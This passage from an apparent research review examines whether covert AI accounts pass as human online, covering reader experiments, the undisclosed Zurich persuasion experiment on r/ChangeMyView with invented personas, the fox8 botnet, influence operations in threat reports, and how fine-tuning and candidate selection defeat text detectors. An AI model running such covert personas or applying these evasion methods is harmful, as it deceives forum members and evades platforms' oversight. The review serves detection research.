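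A follow-up, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), tested people who read the conversations without taking part. The 1,095 participants saw two threads from the server, each with its first five replies, and were asked to click on every reply written by a bot. Accuracy was again 42%. The match means little, because the second survey used the same format, in which people mark only what they suspect, and bots had written 85% of the replies in the collection it drew on.

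There is no sign of a group of expert readers in the perfect scores, even though participants took a median of six minutes over the survey, far longer than most people would spend on ten replies in a feed. Fifty-four people classified every reply in one thread correctly, and two did so for both threads. If all 1,095 participants had guessed by tossing a coin, about 67 would have got at least one thread right and one would have got both.

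### Two Reddit threads side by side

When readers choose between a human thread and an AI thread, the mix of human and AI accounts is no longer a problem. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) took real Reddit posts and their comments from December 2023 and used GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B to replace each comment with a new one. The models received the post and the AI comments generated so far, but not the human comments. Both versions of a thread had the same usernames, the same order of replies and comments of about the same length. The prompts told the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no individual personas. Participants saw the two versions side by side, knew that one was AI-generated, and picked the one they thought was human.

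After attention checks, 203 participants and 1,205 judgments remained. Participants chose correctly 61% of the time: 66% against GPT-4o and 56% against Llama.

With the formula for paired choices, 61% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4. By this measure, the Notre Dame students, who scored 42%, separated bots from humans slightly better than the readers who scored 61%. The tasks and models differed too much to rank the two groups, but the mismatch is a good reason not to compare headline percentages from different designs.

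Bouleimen and colleagues report that readers mistook AI threads for human ones 39% of the time. When readers must choose between two threads, a machine that blended in completely would fool them 50% of the time, so 39% falls short of that. They note that 39% exceeds "the 30% misclassification threshold traditionally associated with passing the Turing Test", but Turing set no such pass mark. The 30% comes from his forecast of how machines would do under live questioning by about 2000.

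The researchers expected longer threads to be easier to judge, since a model has more chances to make a mistake. They tried six lengths, from one comment to 16, and found no clear effect. Readers did best with eight comments and were close to guessing with 16. Accuracy differed significantly from the single-comment result only at eight comments, and one such difference among five comparisons could easily be luck. Some participants may have stopped reading the longest threads.

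### A 2026 model and a LinkedIn feed

These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6 alongside Gemma3:4b, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer. They took six real LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and asked each model to refine them in four ways. Each of 214 participants saw four posts in a mock feed, one original and three altered. Participants first rated the posts for trustworthiness and transparency, with no mention of AI. The researchers then asked them whether a human had written each post entirely without AI.

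Participants identified 43.0% of the altered posts as AI and 67.3% of the originals as human. Overall accuracy was 49%, and Joos and colleagues conclude that readers cannot detect the alteration, which seems too strong. "Don't know" answers, 13% of the total, counted as wrong, and three quarters of the posts were altered, so someone who called every post AI would have scored 75%. Participants called 43% of the altered posts AI but only 22% of the originals, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6, similar to that of the Notre Dame students.

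Readers flagged 49% of the posts altered by Claude, the more capable model, and 37% of those altered by Gemma, perhaps because Claude's polish is more recognisable. Asking the models to avoid sounding like AI did not make their posts harder to spot. Readers flagged 45% of those posts, compared with 39% after a plain request to refine the text.

These results are limited evidence about whether AI accounts can go unnoticed. A person wrote each post and a model edited it, so the study did not test an agent running an account. Editing also preserves much of the original, which should make the posts harder to detect than ones a model wrote from scratch. With only six originals, one or two unusual posts could have shifted the results.

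### The cues readers use

Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants how they had recognised the AI threads, and analysed the answers of the 58 who had been right at least 80% of the time. More than four fifths of these answers mentioned style. In the paper's table, 49.1% described the AI text as too formal, polished or robotic, but in its text, that figure refers to tone, meaning a lack of sarcasm and humour. About a fifth said that the AI commenters lacked personality and agreed with each other too much, and 16% complained of needless explanation.

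Most of the 58 may have qualified by luck, so this may not be advice from experts. Each participant judged six pairs and needed at least five correct answers to qualify. If all 203 participants had had the same 61% chance of judging each pair correctly, about 51 would still have qualified.

Readers' explanations for their choices may not be reliable either. Fourteen per cent said they had recognised the AI by the length of its replies, although the researchers had matched the lengths. These readers may have been reacting to how little content the replies had for their length, or they may have chosen first and found a reason afterwards.

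The Notre Dame students gave similar reasons for suspicion, citing perfect grammar, rigid and repetitive structure, odd analogies, and too many emojis and hashtags. Most of these cues are typical of a chatbot's default style, so they help readers spot accounts whose operators haven't changed it. They can also lead readers to suspect people who write carefully, such as the autistic and second-language writers who already face false accusations.

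Readers spotted AI posts more easily when the posts included images, at least in 2025. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* reports a d′ of 0.87 for text-only social media posts and 2.83 for posts with text and images. At those levels, an unbiased reader would catch about 67% of the text-only AI posts and 92% of those with images. Participants cited mismatches between image and text as one of the main reasons for their judgments. Image generators have improved since then, so the figure for posts with images is probably more out of date than the text-only one.

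Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to help much. In the team experiment, where nobody warned participants about AI, Yan and colleagues found no reliable link between participants' scores on an AI literacy test and their ability to tell agents from humans.

### Readers who compare notes

Members of a real forum can pool their suspicions. The most detailed evidence on whether this works comes from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community that tries to tell real media from AI-generated ones. It deals with images and videos much more than text, so its results apply only loosely to forum posts.

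*Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) analysed a year of the community's activity. Some members challenge others by posting an item whose origin they already know. They send the answer privately to the community's moderation bot, which publishes it 12 hours later with a score for how far the comments leaned towards "AI". Both the answer and the score were available for 285 challenges.

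The community's overall leaning was right 72.3% of the time. It identified 95 of 119 AI items (a detection rate of 80%) but also misjudged 55 of 166 real items as AI (a false-accusation rate of 33%), for a d′ of about 1.3. The group was self-selected, and the items had been chosen for their difficulty. Many posters never confirmed their answers, and those who did may have picked different material from those who didn't.

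Individual comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time. A majority vote among these comments was right on 85% of the 27 posts that had at least four, but on only 45% of the 20 posts that had exactly three. These samples are small, but the lower figure is plausible. When most commenters lean towards "AI", two can easily outvote the one who correctly identifies a real photograph.

The other advantage of a group is that one member may check an outside source, and one good check can settle a thread. Only 3.9% of individual comments cited such a source, for example a reverse image search that found the original, but 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole threads mentioned this kind of evidence. Elmas sees this as a filter that brings out the most reliable evidence. Simple pooling could produce much the same increase, since a thread with six comments would contain at least one such check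 about 21% of the time. A forum comment rarely has an original to find, so readers of text would have to check other things, such as whether the account's stories about itself are true.

*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) used a setting closer to an ordinary feed, a private social platform with 305 accounts, 80 of them bots. Over five days, participants reported accounts they suspected, without ever learning whether they were right. Of the 225 people recruited, 86 participated actively. Combining their reports with automated detectors worked better than using either alone. The bots had learned by trial and error when to post, follow and like, but the paper does not describe them as LLM agents, so the result is more about pooling reports than about recognising machine-written text.

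Suspicion seems to deserve more weight when several people reach it separately. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) examines queries to Botometer, a public tool that estimates how automated a Twitter account looks. Accounts that many people had checked independently received more reliable scores than those only one person had checked. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in online book reviews. Lone reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult for dull writing, even about two books that could not contain any LLM text. When several reviewers made the accusation about the same book, some also had evidence. For two gardening books, they pointed to an author who did not seem to exist or to AI-generated pictures.

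### Seeing bots that are not there

In October 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua published *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"). The article is based on a 2023 Indiana University study by Yan, Yang and colleagues, *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, which predates the spread of LLM agents. These researchers are a different group from the Yan and colleagues who ran the team experiment.

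The Indiana researchers asked 964 people what share of social media accounts were bots, and the average answer was 31.9%. Twitter's 2021 estimate for spam and false accounts was 5%, and an academic estimate for 2017 was 9% to 15%. Participants then labelled 20 Twitter profiles, half of them bot-like, without learning whether they were right. Afterwards, their average estimate rose to 37.8%.

Yan, Yang and colleagues describe this as a bias that exposure to bots made worse. The first estimate looks too high, although nobody knows the true figure. The increase is easier to justify, because people who have just seen profiles, half of which look like bots, have some reason to raise their estimate. The study also had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing the profiles.

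Before the task, participants rated their ability to recognise bots at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, but these ratings explained less than 1% of the variation in their accuracy. Those whose confidence rose most during the task did slightly worse than the others.

The Texty article also discusses people who dismiss political opponents as bots. The Indiana experiments did not test this, and the paper on them cites earlier work for it. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* provides some support by citing a 2024 study by Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, who found that Twitter users increasingly used bot accusations to discredit and dehumanise others in political arguments. In the team experiment, "disagree" was one of the words that distinguished the explanations of participants who had called a teammate AI or had chosen the wrong label. In the Texty article, Renée DiResta, a former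 research manager at the Stanford Internet Observatory, suggests that an unconfirmed story about Ukrainian strikes on data centres silencing Russian bots appealed to people partly because it is comforting to believe that one's opponents aren't real.

A more suspicious reader catches more bots but also accuses more people of being bots. The table shows three hypothetical readers who all have a d′ of 0.6 and differ only in how readily they call an account a bot. The first has the same rates as the Notre Dame students.

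| Reader (d′ = 0.6) | Detection rate | False-accusation rate | Accuracy if 71% of accounts are AI | Accuracy if 5% are AI | Accusations that are correct if 5% are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 23% | 9% | 42% | 88% | 12% |
| Neutral | 62% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 8% |
| Suspicious | 91% | 77% | 72% | 26% | 6% |

The three readers are equally able to tell a bot from a person, but the suspicious reader would have looked like the best detector in the Notre Dame experiment, where 71% of the listed accounts were bots. On a forum where 5% of accounts are AI, the same reader would wrongly accuse 77% of the human members, and only 6% of the accusations would be correct, compared with 5% if accounts were picked at random. The trusting reader would miss most of the bots in both places but would wrongly accuse far fewer of the forum's human members.

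Something similar seems to have happened on r/RealOrAI, where members became readier to call everything AI, which hurt people who had posted real photographs. Over the year, the odds that the community would call a real item AI rose by about 16% a month. Its odds of catching an AI item rose by about 14% a month, an increase that just missed statistical significance. Elmas's introduction describes a decline in accuracy, but the change was not statistically significant.

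## Undisclosed AI accounts in live communities

Unlike the participants in these experiments, members of a real forum have not signed up for a study. The evidence about them is patchier because it comes from operators who confessed or were caught.

### Four months on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users, members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes a poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers who identified themselves as a University of Zurich team ran 34 AI accounts there without telling members, moderators or Reddit.

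An anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without recent knowledge and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the LLMs saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another LLM had guessed from the poster's history. In the third condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past. For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and an LLM judge chose one in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted.

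The researchers counted 1,783 comments by the accounts, which earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. In the draft, deltas went to 18% of personalised replies, 17% of generic ones and 9% of those from the specially trained model, compared with 3% for human commenters. Those rates cover only 478 of 1,061 posts, because the researchers left out posts that had since disappeared. Across all 1,783 comments, the rate works out to 7.7%. The deltas show that people read the comments and took them seriously.

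The draft contains only one observation about whether the accounts passed as human. The researchers wrote that members "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments".

This is a borderline case of covert blending because a person approved every message, which would normally make the model a tool. But the models did all the writing, and readers could not hold anyone responsible for what the invented characters told them. The experiment is better evidence about whether forum members notice AI text under a false identity than about whether an agent can run an account unaided.

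### The argument about ethics

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators told the community about the experiment on 26 April, in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They wrote that they would have refused permission, and that the forum was "a decidedly human space". They objected to the profiling of members and to the false identities, which included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. They also complained that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" reviewed by the university's ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting the commission again.

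404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the remaining accounts. The title of The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) comes from Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades.

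The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the principal investigator but maintained that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later shifted its position, saying that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study started, and that responsibility lay with the researchers, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The researchers decided not to publish.

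The researchers argued that the subject mattered enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, that a person had reviewed each comment, and that "an unaware setting was necessary" for a realistic test. They later apologised.

The argument that the experiment had to be secret is half right. A warning would have put members on alert and changed what the experiment measured. But that doesn't justify hiding it from the moderators, one of whom says in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* that the forum is happy to help researchers who approach it first. It also doesn't excuse the prompt that falsely told the profiling model that members had given informed consent. The team experiment by Yan and colleagues also kept people unsuspecting, but those people had joined a study. The moderators' example of a better method was OpenAI's test on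 a downloaded copy of the forum, but a test on an archive can't show whether live members would notice anything.

The deception also revealed very little about how well AI accounts can blend in covertly. The researchers reported no survey of members' suspicions, though one would have been more informative than a count of public complaints. Any future test on a live community needs a way to obtain consent without alerting the people being observed.

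### Why nobody complained

The observers were forum members who didn't know about the experiment, and hardly any of them were exposed to it for its full four months. The archive the moderators later released contains 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so nearly every thread had only one comment from the experiment. A reader had to open the account's history to find another comment to compare.

Members also had a reason to keep quiet. The CMV Mod Team's announcement explained that Rule 3 did not stop anyone from discussing the fake accounts under that post, so calling someone a bot in an ordinary thread apparently risked breaking the rule. A member who suspected an account could have reported it privately or done nothing, and neither would have appeared as a complaint in the thread.

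Some of the comments may have had no readers. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported the researchers' statement that Reddit's automated spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other users without telling the person who runs it. Nobody could grow suspicious of a comment posted after its account was shadowbanned, and the researchers did not say when each ban began. The accounts collected more than 20,000 upvotes, however, so many of their comments were visible.

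Even if we take the report of zero accusations at face value, 34 accounts is a small sample, and the true accusation rate could be as high as 8% at 95% confidence. Nobody has reported how often members accused real people of being AI over the same months, either. If members hardly ever accused anyone, we would expect no accusations against these accounts whether or not they seemed human.

Reddit's filters did much better than its members. They caught 21 of the 34 accounts, or 62%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 76%. That interval is too narrow because one team ran all the accounts. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, report Lee's statement that Reddit had detected many of the fake accounts, but also that 13 were still active. Lee also said that Reddit had not known about the experiment. His two statements can both be true if the filters removed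 accounts one at a time for spam-like behaviour and nobody saw the connection. In that case, the filters caught the accounts without recognising them as AI. We can't calculate d′ from the 62% because the filters' false-accusation rate is unknown.

The members did not detect the accounts, but an observer with different information detected and stopped most of them while the experiment was still running.

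### The comments in bulk

The text of the comments gives a second reason to doubt that the accounts were undetectable. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Kokil Jaidka and Saifuddin Ahmed used an LLM to label each of the 1,532 released comments. In 42.9% of them, the account claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, a nationality or having survived something, and 46.1% referred to the identity of the other person or of a group under discussion. Willison noted that the prompt banned lying about facts but allowed the model to make up a persona with past experiences.

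Jaidka and Ahmed then compared the AI comments with published findings on human counter-arguments from the same forum, and found differences on every dimension they compared. Most human comments make no appeal to authority, and those that do tend to rely on personal experience. Nearly all the AI comments appealed to authority, with 74.8% citing outside sources and 64.7% citing experience. Humans agree and disagree with the other party about equally often, whereas 93.3% of the AI comments contained disagreement and 72.6% contained some agreement.

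The size of these gaps is uncertain because the human figures come from other studies. Jaidka and Ahmed say that a comparison within the same threads is still needed. The gap in disagreement is probably the least reliable. The forum requires every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of it, so a collection made up mostly of direct replies would contain a lot of disagreement whoever wrote it.

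The length of the comments may also have been a giveaway. Half were between 200 and 256 words long, which seems a narrow range for 33 supposedly unrelated people arguing about topics as different as Costco chicken and the First Nations. A moderator who saw all the accounts together might have noticed the pattern, but a member who read a single 226-word comment could not have, since many people write comments of that length that cite a source and disagree.

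### A botnet that posted its own refusals

The best-known earlier case is from 2023, when people first began to connect ChatGPT to networks of fake accounts. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase common in ChatGPT's refusals. Operators who post a model's output without reading it sometimes post these refusals. The search found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

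When the researchers examined 100 of those accounts by hand, 76 seemed to belong to people sharing or discussing something ChatGPT had written. Many of the others linked to the same three dubious websites. By following those links, the researchers found 1,140 accounts, which they named "fox8" after one of the sites. These accounts promoted cryptocurrency, used stolen selfies, and followed and replied to one another.

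The accounts were hard to spot individually. Botometer, the public tool for scoring Twitter accounts, rated nearly all of them as human, and Yang and Menczer thought that even experts could not easily classify an account on its own. The accounts were conspicuous as a group because they had an average of 74 followers each, about 14 of whom were other members of the network, and those numbers varied much less than they do among real users.

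Fox8 fooled these observers only because they looked at single accounts, and it would not have come to light if its operator had been more careful. Yang and Menczer called it "likely the tip of the iceberg", and their numbers support this. Their sample of 100 suggests that 24% of the 9,112 accounts, or about 2,200, were bots. The same search had therefore probably found another thousand or so bots that made the same mistake but were never traced to an operator.

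### Operations in the 2026 threat reports

Platforms and AI developers now regularly publish reports on the operations they have shut down. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which despite its title mainly covers the first half of the year, has by far the largest numbers. Meta acted against more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that posted AI-generated "engagement bait", designed to attract reactions, to find targets for gift-card fraud. It also found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone in Pakistan had mass-produced, probably to use once they were old enough to look established.

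Neither number counts AI agents that passed as people. The fraud network used AI to make the material that lured victims, but that doesn't establish whether a person or an AI replied to them. The dormant accounts had hardly posted, so readers had almost nothing to judge them by.

Meta removed a much smaller network of four Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran, some of which posed as ordinary Americans, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The invented people included students, activists and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) reports that about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram profiles, although nobody knows how many of those followers were fake.

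OpenAI can observe operations through the ChatGPT accounts that operators use. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign, probably from China, in which operators invented American and Chinese-immigrant characters to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, and had it polish their internal work reports, which discussed how they kept the operation secret. The campaign achieved "basically nothing", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026).

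In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a group of Russian users promoting a supposed expert body, the International Burke Institute. They used ChatGPT to write posts and comments, mostly in English, for X, Facebook, LinkedIn, Telegram and Substack. However, Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, notes that they did not depend on a large number of bots to make the content go viral.

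The amount of attention such posts receive seems to have little to do with AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) compares posts that one operation generated in the same batch. Some drew tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and the main difference was probably how popular the posting account already was.

The clearest example of a model running accounts, as opposed to writing for them, is a commercial "influence-as-a-service" operation that Anthropic described in 2025. Anthropic's model Claude decided when bot accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) says the operation ran more than 100 accounts and reached tens of thousands of real ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August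 2026, also includes influence operations.

In most of the other cases, people ran the accounts and used a model to write or translate. They lied about who they were but chose what to post themselves, so these operations are at most partial examples of covert blending. Meta wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet seen hostile operators use agentic AI extensively at scale. There is therefore still little public evidence of the large groups of cooperating agents that Schroeder and colleagues fear.

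These reports also contain little information about readers, because the companies' methods can expose an account even if it has fooled everyone who read it. Meta relies on behavioural and technical signals that work however convincing the text is, while OpenAI and Anthropic can see what their own customers ask for.

### Caught or confessed

All these cases are public because something gave the operator away or the operator admitted it. They therefore set a minimum for how many covert accounts exist, but no maximum. If 20 operations came to light in a year, the published reports would look the same whether those were 80% of 25 operations or 2% of 1,000.

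The operators who get caught may also be less skilled than those who don't. Fox8 shows how good a careless operator was in 2023, and a search for refusals misses operators who filter them out. OpenAI and Anthropic can observe only people who use their services, so neither can see an operator who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on private hardware.

Selection also affects how harmless the known cases look. An operation that is stopped early has had no time to find an audience, so the threat reports don't show that AI accounts rarely find one. In a filing under the EU's disinformation code, Meta reported that it removed campaigns in Poland and Belarus before they could build authentic audiences. Because Meta acted early, the campaigns' small reach is weak evidence of what the accounts would have achieved if left alone.

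Publication adds a bias in the other direction, because companies choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable it found (CyberScoop, 2026). The public record therefore omits operators who were careful enough to avoid detection, as well as many who were caught but whose cases weren't interesting enough to publish.

The Zurich experiment is valuable here despite its flaws, because its operators disclosed the accounts themselves, including the 13 that nobody had stopped. That gives us the total number of accounts there were to find, which is usually unknown. But the experiment involved only one team, using models from 2024, on one forum.

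### How common covert AI accounts are

There seems to be no credible estimate of what share of accounts on any large platform are covert AI agents. Meta's figures count only what it found. The older estimates for Twitter, between 5% and 15%, cover spam and simple automation from before LLM agents existed.

The obvious method is to run a detector on a random sample of accounts. Yang and Menczer tried it in May 2023. They averaged the scores that OpenAI's text classifier gave to each account's tweets, and chose the threshold that best separated the fox8 bots from known humans. When they applied it to 1,986 random accounts, it flagged 815 (41%). They did not believe this result, and when they checked the 250 highest scorers by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Tweets as short as "thank you" and "amen" had scored above the threshold.

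If a detector's error rates are known, a standard correction gives the true share:

AI share = (flagged share − false-accusation rate) / (detection rate − false-accusation rate)

If the scores follow bell curves, the averages and spreads that Yang and Menczer report imply that their threshold caught about 97% of the bots and wrongly flagged about 34% of the humans. Putting those rates into the formula lowers the estimate from 41% to 11%. But the random accounts included many with only one or two short tweets, so the false-accusation rate among them was probably higher. If that rate was 38%, the estimate falls to 5%, and if it was 41%, the estimate falls to zero.

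*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (September 2026) avoids part of this problem by measuring change. It uses two detectors to score 223,775 comments from 149 Reddit communities, and compares communities where people go for information with control communities, before and after ChatGPT's release. A detector's errors do not distort this comparison if it wrongly flags the same share of human comments in every community and in both periods. With one detector, machine-written comments fell by 5.7% in the informational communities relative to the controls (95% interval 0.7% to 11.2%). The second detector showed almost no difference.

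This is good evidence that AI comments did not increase faster in the informational communities than elsewhere. It doesn't show how many there are, because a rise that affected every community equally would not show up in the comparison. The detector behind the 5.7% could also reliably recognise comments from only one model, GPT-4o. And the study counts texts rather than accounts, so a person who pastes in an answer from ChatGPT adds to the total, as most of the people in Yang and Menczer's sample of 100 would have done.

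A better estimate would need accounts whose origin is already known. If a platform planted AI accounts with its users' agreement and its filters caught 62% of them, then it could estimate from 620 caught undisclosed AI accounts that there were about 1,000 in total. This assumes that the filters catch planted and undisclosed accounts at the same rate. Researchers would model the planted accounts on operators they can imagine, so the estimate would be too low if the real accounts were better at hiding.

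## Detection by machine, from single posts to whole accounts

Readers report only a fraction of the accounts on a large platform, so a platform that wants to find covert AI accounts also needs software. How well the software works depends on whether it has one post, a conversation or an account's whole history to analyze. It also depends on whether its developers have already collected text from the model behind the account.

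### Three kinds of detector

Hager and colleagues sort detectors into statistical methods, trained classifiers and LLMs acting as judges.

Statistical methods exploit the way LLMs write. A model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives every possible next token a probability. A detector can run a finished text back through a model and record the probability of each token that actually appears. After "Water your tomatoes in the", a model might give "morning" a probability of 0.6 and "bath" one of 0.0001. The detector then averages the logarithms of these probabilities over all n tokens:

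average log-likelihood = (1/n) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

LLMs mostly pick probable tokens, while people more often pick tokens that a model rates as unlikely, so a high average token probability points to AI. The last step is to choose a cut-off for that average, ideally by scoring some texts whose origin is known.

DetectGPT, a refinement of this method, makes many small changes to a passage without altering its meaning and measures how far the probability falls. Almost any rewording of an LLM's own passage tends to make it less probable, while rewording a human passage usually makes less difference.

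Ideally the probabilities come from the model that wrote the text, but a forum's owner rarely knows which model that was, and a poor substitute can make the method useless. When Hager and colleagues ran DetectGPT on their Turing-test transcripts using probabilities from a small 2022 model, it picked the human conversation 46% of the time, no better than guessing. People who write carefully can also produce predictable text, which may be one reason detectors misclassify their writing as machine-generated.

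Developers train a classifier on a large set of texts labelled "human" or "AI". The software converts each text into numbers, predicts its label, and adjusts its internal settings to reduce its errors. The developers then test it on texts they left out of the training. Many classifiers build on a small language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which already represents how words relate to one another. On the Turing-test transcripts, a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 47%, while one built on a compact version of BERT scored 78%. The humans and the machines seem to have used similar words but put them together differently.

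A classifier can pick up any difference between its human and AI examples, including differences that have nothing to do with AI in general. If all the AI examples come from one model, the classifier may learn to recognise that model and miss others.

The third method is to show an LLM the text and ask whether a human or an AI wrote it. This needs no labelled examples, and the LLM can use the meaning of the text, for example when a witness claims to have grown up in two different cities.

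Hager and colleagues class GPTZero as statistical, but they also describe it as trained to find patterns in text from popular LLMs. That training would explain why it did so badly on ELIZA, whose canned replies do not resemble LLM text.

### Imitating real users

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) examined how well a trained classifier can tell short AI-written social media replies from human ones. They collected 20 real replies from each of 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's r/politics and 59 groups of similar Bluesky accounts. They then asked nine open-weight models, eight of them small, to imitate these users. Each model was given a post that the user had answered and a description of the user's interests and style, and wrote a one-sentence reply. They trained a BERT classifier on equal numbers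 of human and AI replies and tested it on replies it had not seen.

The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters sounded no more human than the small models. One of the most useful clues was the toxicity score, an estimate of how hostile a text is. Developers train most chatbots to be polite, but political arguments on Reddit are often hostile.

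The researchers then tried to make the imitations more convincing. They gave the models more information about each user and fine-tuned some of them (trained them further on a smaller set of examples). The best combinations lowered the classifier's accuracy by roughly ten points. Finally, each model wrote 20 candidate replies to every post, and a separate program chose the one most likely to pass as human. This usually lowered accuracy by another five to ten points, to 70–80%.

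Describing the user to the model had almost no effect on the classifier's accuracy. In the Turing tests, by contrast, a persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate against human interrogators. The two kinds of persona differed, but it seems a description can change the impression a model makes on people without removing the traces a classifier uses.

An accuracy of 75% on an even mix of human and AI texts corresponds to a d′ of about 1.3 if the classifier has no bias toward either label, which is higher than people achieved in most of the reading experiments. The figure is flattering because the classifier had thousands of labelled examples from the same models in the same setup, whereas the owner of a gardening forum has none from whatever model its covert accounts use. But the classifier also had only one sentence to judge at a time, which made the task harder.

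Pagan and colleagues also found a trade-off between sounding human and matching the meaning of the real user's reply. To compare meanings, they converted each AI reply and the real user's reply into vectors, which are lists of numbers that point in similar directions when two texts mean similar things. The cosine similarity between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. The table gives the median similarity for the original setup and for two ways of choosing among the 20 candidate replies.

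| Platform | Original setup | Chosen for closest meaning | Chosen to seem human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The two selection methods picked the same candidate only 5–10% of the time, compared with 5% expected by chance. A reply close in meaning to the real one was therefore rarely the one that seemed most human.

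This trade-off is a serious problem for social scientists who want to use LLMs to simulate online conversations, which is the use the researchers had in mind. It matters less for covert accounts. The similarity score compares a reply with what one particular person wrote, but two people answering the same post will often say different things, and an account that only has to fit in can say any of them. The trade-off might hamper an operator who has to deliver a set message, but the experiment didn't test that.

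### When the model is unfamiliar

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested how well detectors work when their developers lack examples from the model that wrote the posts. They took 11,000 tweets from before March 2022 on 11 contentious subjects, such as Brexit and abortion, and had four LLMs from OpenAI and Meta write tweets that took the same positions. They used the models both in their standard form and after fine-tuning on up to 2,000 unrelated tweets. Fine-tuning cost at most $26.

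The table shows how often three observers were right about tweets from GPT-4o, the model that was hardest to detect after fine-tuning.

| Observer | Standard GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, with no extra training | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The human judges were 250 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, who made about 7,000 judgments in total. They were already poor at recognising the standard model's tweets, so their accuracy had much less room to fall than the software's. The classifier's accuracy fell 28 points but was still well above theirs. GPTZero's fell from nearly perfect on the standard model's tweets to chance.

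Persona prompts had no such effect on GPTZero in the experiment by Hager and colleagues. This is probably because a prompt changes the subject and tone of a model's writing but not the model itself, whereas fine-tuning changes the probabilities from which the model draws each word. The texts also differed in length, since a tweet is much shorter than a witness's half of a conversation, and GPTZero may have changed between the two studies.

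Dawkins and colleagues then trained classifiers on tweets from one model and tested them on tweets from another. Classifiers trained only on standard models' tweets scored 50–56% on tweets from fine-tuned models. Training on tweets from a closely related fine-tuned model worked much better, but not as well as training on tweets from the target model itself. For one small Llama model, the classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to 78% when the training tweets came from a version fine-tuned on more of the same data. The researchers conclude that these methods can't work if the operator keeps the fine-tuned model private.

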